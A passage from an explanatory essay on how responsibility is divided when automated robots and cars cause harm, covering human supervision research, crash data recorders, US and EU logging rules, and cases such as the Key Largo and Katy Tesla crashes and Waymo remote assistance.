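The tenth emergency is a good example. None of the participants could have saved the drone, so none of them deserved blame for failing to. Those with several actions nevertheless felt more responsible, probably because they assumed that a different choice would have worked. The people with one action were nearer the truth. Faas and colleagues conclude that participants felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice, but in the round that they were rating, the choice only looked meaningful. (The crash was certain, so Douer and Meyer's measure would have no uncertainty to divide between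 human and machine.)

A manufacturer could therefore make supervisors feel responsible by giving them several useless buttons. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and think they shouldn't satisfy laws like the AI Act. For the same reason, a supervisor's remorse is poor evidence against her. If she tells an investigator that she should have stopped the robot, someone still has to check whether she could have.

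People can also feel too little responsibility. The minder who sent out a robot with a cracked camera may think the accident had nothing to do with her, because the robot was driving itself. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* links people's sense of control over events to feelings of responsibility and regret, and discusses the loss of that sense as one reason operators perform badly when automation fails. A weak sense of responsibility doesn't excuse her, but it may make her less careful next time. How responsible supervisors feel therefore matters for preventing accidents, but blame should depend on what they knew and could do.

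### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms, such as programs that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by a computer, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

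He thinks none of these approaches works. An official who approves everything the computer recommends can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions. Discretion doesn't help much because people are bad at judging when to overrule an algorithm. American judges, for example, have often overruled recommendations to release defendants, and have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The documents that call for meaningful oversight don't define it precisely. Many recommend explaining the algorithm to its users, but experiments have found that explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more.

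Green also claims that oversight rules let agencies and vendors avoid accountability, because they can praise the algorithm when it works and blame the operator when it doesn't. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a faulty facial recognition match. The police chief and the three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the chief said that the detective and a commanding officer had faced discipline. Green argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible, because they had chosen a system that the chief admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

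The first claim is better supported because it draws on many experiments, while the second, like Elish's argument, relies on a few well-chosen cases. Green doesn't measure how often vendors escape accountability, or whether they would have paid more if no official had been involved. He also concedes that the Detroit officers could have investigated properly before arresting anyone.

### How far it applies to robots

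Some of Green's evidence is about machines, including Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which argues that companies automate a job because machines do it better than people, then ask people to check the machines. This fits a self-driving car that is safer than most drivers. It fits the warehouse robot less well, since any adult could recognise the man it failed to detect. The minder has better judgment than the robot but too little time to use it, while a judge has plenty of time but may be no better than the algorithm at predicting who will reoffend.

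Mistaken interventions also do less harm in a warehouse. A judge who wrongly overrules an algorithm may keep somebody in jail, whereas a minder who needlessly stops a robot delays a parcel. If a needless stop costs £2 and an injury costs £100,000, she should press the button whenever the chance of injury exceeds 1 in 50,000, so she could be wrong nearly every time and still be useful. That isn't true of every robot, because a car that brakes suddenly on a motorway can cause the accident its supervisor was trying to prevent.

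Green's claim about accountability applies better to blame than to compensation. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged Vasquez and nobody at Uber, much as he would predict. But a manufacturer in the EU can't use a supervisor's mistake to reduce what it owes a bystander harmed by a defective robot. The operating company benefits more from having a supervisor to blame, because its own carelessness is harder to prove.

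He proposes instead that an agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then obtain public approval. A warehouse doesn't need public approval for its robots, but its insurer or safety regulator could ask for evidence that the planned oversight works.

### Making supervision work

Defenders of oversight reply that it often fails because organisations do it badly. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces harm, so having a person present is not enough. They criticise arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". They propose a framework but do not test whether supervision can meet this standard. The evidence for particular improvements varies.

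Green accepts that training reduces automation bias but cites research showing that it doesn't eliminate it. He also mentions child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overruled many of an algorithm's errors, so people can sometimes correct a system's mistakes. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* reports that aviation guidelines now recommend that pilots regularly practise flying by hand. Such training is practical for an operating company's staff, but George Nasser, who led the Macquarie study, thinks it unrealistic to expect everyone who buys a car to be trained. Teaching people about a system's limits may not be enough either. Devdiscourse's *AI-powered driving systems may trigger complacency* reports an experiment in which drivers' trust in Level 2 automation rose with use, whatever they had learned about it beforehand.

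**Workload limits.** *Introducing ROADS* (2025) tested remote operators who handled requests for help from automated vehicles at roadworks. Operators left vehicles waiting least when they had one request and most when they had four, and they also differed most from one another when they had four. They neglected vehicles less when they planned a path than when they used a more demanding method, specifying the vehicle's trajectory. A legal limit on the number of robots per person would therefore be crude, because the right number depends on the task and the screen. A company can find that number by testing its own staff.

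**Breaks in the monotony.** Mishler and Chen asked some of their students eight simple questions during the drive, such as whether January is the first month of the year. These students missed 2.0% of the dangerous cars, while students who heard no questions missed 5.5%. Questions about the road, such as the current speed limit, didn't help, perhaps because students had to look away from the traffic to answer them. Asking eight questions in 45 minutes takes little effort, but nobody knows whether the benefit would last through months of shifts.

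**Better interfaces.** Nasser's team recommends displays that continuously show what the system is doing and where its limits are. *Attune* (2026), which presents a tool for studying the attention of remote robot supervisors, cites research showing that poor interfaces overload operators and direct their attention to the wrong things. This is consistent with Green's evidence on explanations. A screen that marks every person the robot has detected lets the supervisor spot anyone it has missed, whereas an explanation of why the robot thinks the aisle is clear may only persuade her that it is.

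Alertness checks are a weaker kind of interface. Train drivers have long had to press a pedal or acknowledge a signal to show they are awake. According to *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026), they learn to do this automatically, even when their attention has lapsed. Tesla's old check for a hand on the wheel had the same weakness.

**Authority to stop the machine.** In the drone experiment, participants who had a choice and felt more autonomous also made better decisions. In the 2024 paper, each extra point on the seven-point autonomy scale was associated with about five percentage points higher accuracy. But participants learned after every emergency whether they had saved the drone, so success may have made them feel more autonomous, rather than the reverse. Nobody in any of these experiments risked a reprimand for stopping a machine unnecessarily, so the experiments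 can't show how much the threat of discipline slows a supervisor down.

Some oversight doesn't depend on fast reactions. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which people study a system's performance over days or weeks and then redesign it or change how the organisation uses it. For example, an engineer who reviews a month of near misses can see that many happen at blind corners and slow the robots there. Because she has days to notice the pattern, her employer can reasonably hold her responsible if she ignores it.

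A company can also test whether its real-time supervision works before anyone gets hurt. It could push a dummy into a robot's path at random moments on ordinary shifts, with the robot's detection of people switched off and nobody nearby, and count how often the minder stops the robot. If minders stop it 8 times out of 50, the company can expect them to fail about five times out of six.

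## Engineering records of who was in control

A company can measure how often its minders fail by pushing a dummy into a robot's path, but an injured worker has to prove what happened in one particular accident. The minder's memory of a two-second event won't help much, and she, her employer and the manufacturer all have reasons to describe it in their own favour. The case may therefore depend on what the robot recorded.

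### What a useful record holds

To divide responsibility for an accident, an investigator needs to know:

- the robot's mode (automatic or manual) throughout the final seconds, not only at impact
- what its sensors picked up and how its software interpreted that
- each warning it gave, and when the warning reached the supervisor
- when any handover happened and what triggered it
- what the supervisor could see, where she was looking and what she pressed
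- which version of the software was running

The software version matters most for a learning robot. A log can show that the camera system labelled a man as a shadow, but not why. Engineers who have the images and the exact version can rerun the software on those images and check whether an earlier version would have recognised him.

The clocks in the robot and the control room also need to match. If they differ by a second, a warning that came 1.5 seconds before the injury could seem to have come 0.5 or 2.5 seconds before it, which might make the minder look helpless or careless. Recording where she was looking also has a drawback, because it means filming her all day.

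### Recorders that the law requires

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data in a crash. US rules don't require carmakers to install one, but they specify what it must store. This includes the car's speed, the position of the accelerator and whether the driver was braking, recorded twice a second for the five seconds before the crash. In December 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, extended this to 20 seconds for later models, with ten readings a second. The required data don't include whether an automated system was driving or what it had detected.

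A United Nations regulation, which the EU and Britain apply, requires another recorder in cars with Level 3 lane-keeping systems. It logs each time the system switches on or off, and whether the driver switched it off with a button or overrode it by steering, braking or accelerating. It also logs requests to take over, emergency manoeuvres and collisions, along with the software version. It must hold 2,500 entries, enough for roughly six months of driving. But it doesn't have to store what the car sensed or where the driver was looking, and it records times only to the second, so a warning 1.5 seconds before impact could appear in the log as one or two seconds before. One-second precision is good enough for an ordinary handover, in which the driver gets at least ten seconds before the car starts to stop by itself, but not for a handover requested just before a crash.

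The logging duty in Article 12 of the AI Act is much vaguer. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lives, including events that help to identify risks and to monitor the system after sale. The Act specifies what the log must contain only for systems that identify people at a distance, such as the face-recognising security robot. That log must include when the system was used, which database it searched, and who confirmed the match. The Act doesn't require a surgical robot's log to name the surgeon. The duty doesn't apply directly to cars, and for other systems it starts on the same postponed dates as the oversight rules.

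From January 2027 the EU's Machinery Regulation will require a log, available for five years, of interventions in a machine and of its safety software versions. A machine whose behaviour can evolve by itself must also record how its safety software made decisions, and its maker must keep that data for a year. This is closer to what the injured worker needs. But under the regulation, both records exist exclusively to show a national authority that the machine complies. A manufacturer might use that wording to resist a court order to disclose them to the worker.

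### The ethical black box

The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed a more general solution in 2017. They argued that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. The box would continuously record what the robot senses and its internal state, including its decisions. In 2022 they and their colleagues published a draft open standard for ethical black boxes in social robots, such as those that keep elderly people company.

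They also planned trials using staged accidents, with real robots and with volunteers playing the injured person, the witnesses and the investigators. In one scenario, an elderly woman lies on the floor with a broken arm while her care robot wanders around the flat. Investigators have to work out whether the robot made her fall and why it didn't raise the alarm. A video doorbell or a neighbour could help with the first question, but the second depends on whether the robot detected the fall, which only its own data can show.

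Staged accidents are a good way to test whether a log holds the right information, but not whether investigators will get it, because the volunteers have no reason to delete anything.

### Ten seconds before a crash

Consider a Level 2 car travelling at 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second, towards a lorry that has broken down in its lane.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The driver |
|---|---|---|
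| 10 | Steers and controls its speed | Looks at her phone |
| 8 | Has not detected the lorry | Could see it if she looked up |
| 5 | Detects an object, labels it "unknown" and carries on | Looks at her phone |
| 1.5 | Sounds a warning | Looks up |
| 0.5 | Switches its automation off | Grabs the wheel |
| 0 | Hits the lorry | Has not braked |

If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the formula from the warehouse gives her 1.5 − 20/16 = 0.25 seconds after the warning to begin braking and still stop in time, which is too short for anyone to react. Professional drivers took 1.14 seconds on average to take over in the manufacturers' tests that Liang and colleagues reviewed, and a driver that quick would still hit the lorry at about 61 km/h. If the car had warned her when it detected the object, she would have had 3.75 seconds, more than the 2.72-second average in their review of mostly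 experimental studies. If she had been watching the road, she would have had 6.75 seconds.

The verdict therefore depends on how much of this the investigators can see.

| What the record contains | What it seems to show | Who looks responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The mode at impact | The automation was off | The driver, as in any ordinary car |
| The mode over the last 30 seconds | The automation drove until half a second before impact | Unclear |
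| The time of the warning as well | She had a quarter of a second to act | The manufacturer |
| Film of the driver as well | She ignored a visible lorry for 6.5 seconds | Mainly the driver |
| The sensor data as well | The car detected something 3.5 seconds before it warned her | Both |

The first row is the worst for her because it leaves out the automation. The third is too favorable to her because it leaves out her phone. A standard American event data recorder would produce something like the first row, showing a steady speed, no pressure on the accelerator and no braking, but nothing about the automation. A driver who was relying on the car would therefore look like one who had fallen asleep. In a Level 3 car, she would have been allowed to look away, so the film would hardly count against her and the late warning would be the main issue.

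Drivers in real crashes of this kind often have time to react. In an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, NHTSA estimated that the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 54% of 109 crashes and for less than two seconds in only 7%. In a partly different set of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. These findings support both Tesla's point that drivers weren't watching and the regulator's concern that the system let them stop watching, so investigators need data on the car as well as the driver.

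### Systems that switch off before impact

Driving automation sometimes switches off just before a crash. NHTSA examined sixteen crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles, and found that, on average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. This doesn't show that Tesla designed it to shift the blame, since a system may also stop steering because it can't handle the situation. Tesla counts a crash against Autopilot in its safety statistics if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact. But an insurer or police officer who checks only whether Autopilot was on at impact would still be misled.

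American crash reporting rules address this by covering a longer period before the crash. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), manufacturers must report a serious crash on a public road if a Level 2 or more advanced system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. Failed or interrupted attempts to switch the system on also count. If the driver in the example had taken control 20 seconds before hitting the lorry, the manufacturer would still have to report the crash if an ambulance took someone to hospital.

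The company has five days to report after it learns of a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For Level 3 and above, the same applies if a vehicle has to be towed away, and less serious crashes go into a monthly report. The deadline for crashes that killed or injured someone used to be one day. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that staff often didn't follow up for several days anyway, so the faster deadline wasn't worth the trouble. The agency also asked there to extend the scheme's paperwork approval for three years.

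A report under this order isn't a finding of fault. The 30-second window catches crashes in which the driver had plenty of time after taking over, as well as those in which she had none, and someone still has to tell them apart. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential, which are the version of the automation, whether the car was somewhere the system was designed to work, and the written description of the crash. An injured person would probably want those three items first. (Waymo says that it doesn't ask for its crash descriptions to stay confidential.)

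The accuracy of the reports depends on the companies that file them. NHTSA says that some companies reported Level 2 systems as fully automated ones, or the reverse, and that it is working with them on corrections. Electrek reports that Tesla is under scrutiny for failing to report Autopilot and Full Self-Driving crashes properly. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The order covers only public roads, so it doesn't require warehouses to report on their robots.

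### The missing data in *Benavides*

The lawsuit over the 2019 Key Largo crash, in which a jury later put 33% of the fault on Tesla, shows what can happen when the fuller record is hard to get. Nobody disputed that George McGee had dropped his phone and was pressing the accelerator, but it was unclear what Autopilot had detected. The evidence of that was in the car's Autopilot computer and in a copy the car had sent to Tesla.

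Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it didn't have this data. According to News Anyway, a small news site, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator had asked for it soon after the crash and had received a drive of unreadable files from a Tesla technician. In October 2024 the victims' experts, including a hacker known as GreenTheOnly, got into the car's computer, which the Highway Patrol still held as evidence. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that GreenTheOnly had found the data on a chip from the car, and that Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. Tesla denied hiding it.

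The recovered files showed that the car had detected the stop sign, the parked Chevrolet and a pedestrian. Without the files, the electronic evidence would have consisted mostly of McGee's speed, his foot on the accelerator and his failure to brake, much like the first row of the table. The files didn't excuse him, but they let the victims argue that a car which had detected the danger should have done more to warn him. Nobody can say how much of the 33% came from these files, because the jury also heard about Autopilot's design and marketing.

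The victims got the data five and a half years after the crash, and only because the police had kept the computer, which would normally have been scrapped by then. Even the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would have run out long before.

There may be a similar dispute in Texas. News Anyway reports that Tesla has said it can't find the complete Autopilot data for a 2021 crash near Houston that injured five police officers, and that the officers' lawyers allege somebody deleted it. The case hasn't reached trial.

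### The crash in Katy

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove off the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and through the front of a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver, Michael Butler, told police he had switched on Autopilot, according to The Straits Times. Avila's family sued him and Tesla within a week. At the time, the main dispute was over what the car had been doing (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*).

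On 22 June Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, posted that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, reached 73 mph and kept pressing after the crash. The NTSB's preliminary findings, published on 15 July in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), identify the system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a different Level 2 product from Autopilot. The NTSB found that Butler had switched the system on and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and that the car was going faster than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed.

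A log of the mode at impact would have left out the machine's part in the ten-second example, but here it could have left out the driver's. Pressing a Tesla's accelerator can override the automation's control of speed without switching everything off, as happened in Key Largo. A log showing only that the system was on might therefore have supported Butler's account, but the position of the pedal settled the matter.

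The pedal data didn't show why Butler pressed the accelerator. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) reports that he said he had been changing the music and then passed out, and that nobody touched the brake in the final minutes. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July, two weeks before the NTSB's report, according to Covering Katy News' *NTSB Confirms Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving Before Fatal Katy-Area Crash*. Manslaughter in Texas requires recklessness, and a man who lost consciousness with his foot on the pedal may not have been reckless. Film of the driver or medical evidence would be more useful than the pedal data for deciding that. The data also can't answer a design question raised by the family's claim against Tesla, whether a car should accept full acceleration towards a house.

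The NTSB hasn't yet determined a probable cause, but its finding matches Tesla's early account, which seems to have been accurate. For more than three weeks, though, the public had only Tesla's word for what its car had recorded, as the *Benavides* lawyers had for years. Tesla was able to release the data within days when the data implicated the driver, though two cases don't establish a pattern.

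### What companies disclosed about remote assistants

A driverless car has no driver to film, but a remote assistant in an office may have told it what to do. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how they use remote assistants. Their answers are the best public evidence so far on who the assistants are and what they can do.

| | Waymo, February 2026 | Tesla, March 2026 |
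|---|---|---|
| Number of assistants | About 70 on duty at any time | Not given |
| Locations | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Austin, Texas, and Palo Alto, California |
| Powers | Advise the car, which can refuse | Advise the car, change its path, nudge it forwards or backwards, and drive it as a last resort |
| Top speed under remote control | 2 mph, with a tool that nobody had used outside training | 10 mph |
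| Response time | Average answer in "a matter of seconds"; typical one-way delay of 0.15 seconds from the US and 0.25 from abroad | Not given |
| How often cars get help | Withheld | Withheld |
| Incidents in which an assistant played a part | Withheld | Withheld |
| Internal rules, such as cars per assistant | Withheld | Withheld |

Both companies said the missing answers would reveal trade secrets. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies had refused to say how often assistants step in.

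Waymo's figures set an upper limit on the time its assistants can spend on each ride. Waymo (2026) reports 3,000 cars providing over 400,000 rides a week. With 70 assistants on duty, that is about 43 cars each. Seventy people working around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, or less than 1.8 minutes per ride even if they never paused. The real figure is presumably much lower, since Waymo says its cars resolve most requests before anyone answers. The job is very different from minding six warehouse robots, because the assistants only answer questions and don't watch the cars.

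Tesla's assistants have more power, so they can bear more responsibility. Tesla says they take direct control only from a standstill and after every other option has failed. Under SAE International's definitions, an assistant becomes a remote driver while steering the car. Whether the assistant or Tesla's software was driving at a given time could therefore depend on exactly when the assistant took control. Tesla says it logs every remote action.

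Response time also matters more for Tesla, because companies whose assistants only give advice can tolerate longer delays, though nobody has established how much longer. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in that time. Other companies reported average delays of 0.08 to 0.3 seconds to the senator, with a worst case of half a second at May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles. Aurora, a driverless truck company, gave no figure. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the company's trucks must be able to stop safely if nobody answers.

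The companies generally keep good records of individual assistants. Aurora starts recording when an assistant opens the software and links the session to her user identity. Waymo logs each exchange and withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake. An investigator can therefore quite easily identify who gave bad advice, but the figures that would show whether the company relies on too few people remain secret.

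A January 2026 incident in Austin shows what such a record can prove. A Waymo car stopped near a school bus and sent an assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. Waymo had said that its cars can reject unsafe advice, but this car did not reject the assistant's answer.

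The log clearly shows the assistant's mistake. It is weaker evidence of whether she was at fault, which depends on what her screen showed and how long she had to look at it. Markey's staff asked whether she had an American driving licence, since Waymo's staff in the Philippines need only a local one, but according to the NTSB this assistant was in Michigan. They also suggested that she had seen out-of-date pictures, which Waymo's records should be able to confirm or rule out. The NTSB describes another case, in which a Waymo car hit a pupil in Santa Monica and an assistant then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The record would help to clear that assistant because she became involved only after the collision.

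No federal standard governs remote assistance. In July 2026 NHTSA invited comments on new guidance covering remote assistance and what companies should do after a crash, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

### Who can get the records

The manufacturer usually holds the most useful data, on its own servers or in a form that only its engineers can easily read. The operating company holds the rotas, training records and control-room footage. Police or a car's owner may have the physical computer.

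Several bodies can demand these records, but they have different powers:

- **NHTSA** can order any company to file reports or answer questions, and can ask the Justice Department to sue one that refuses.
- **The NTSB** can issue subpoenas, and its investigators publish much of what they find.
- **A single senator** can only ask. Markey's letters had no legal force, so the companies could decline to answer at no cost beyond bad publicity.
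- **An injured person** in the United States can demand evidence once she has sued, and a judge can penalise a company that hides or destroys it. She needs to know what to ask for, and in *Benavides* that took an expert hacker. In the EU, a court will be able to order a manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claim is plausible.

Under a 2015 American law, the data in a car's event data recorder belongs to the car's owner or lessee, and other people generally need their consent or a court order to read it. The law doesn't cover the data a car sends to its manufacturer, which tends to include the sensor data.

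The supervisor is often in the weakest position to get these records. Prosecutors who charge a safety driver must share any evidence they have that helps her, but they may never have asked the company for the log of late warnings. Her lawyer can seek a subpoena for it, but the company may prefer that the jury blame only her. An employer could give her a copy of the log after every incident, and a regulator could require this.
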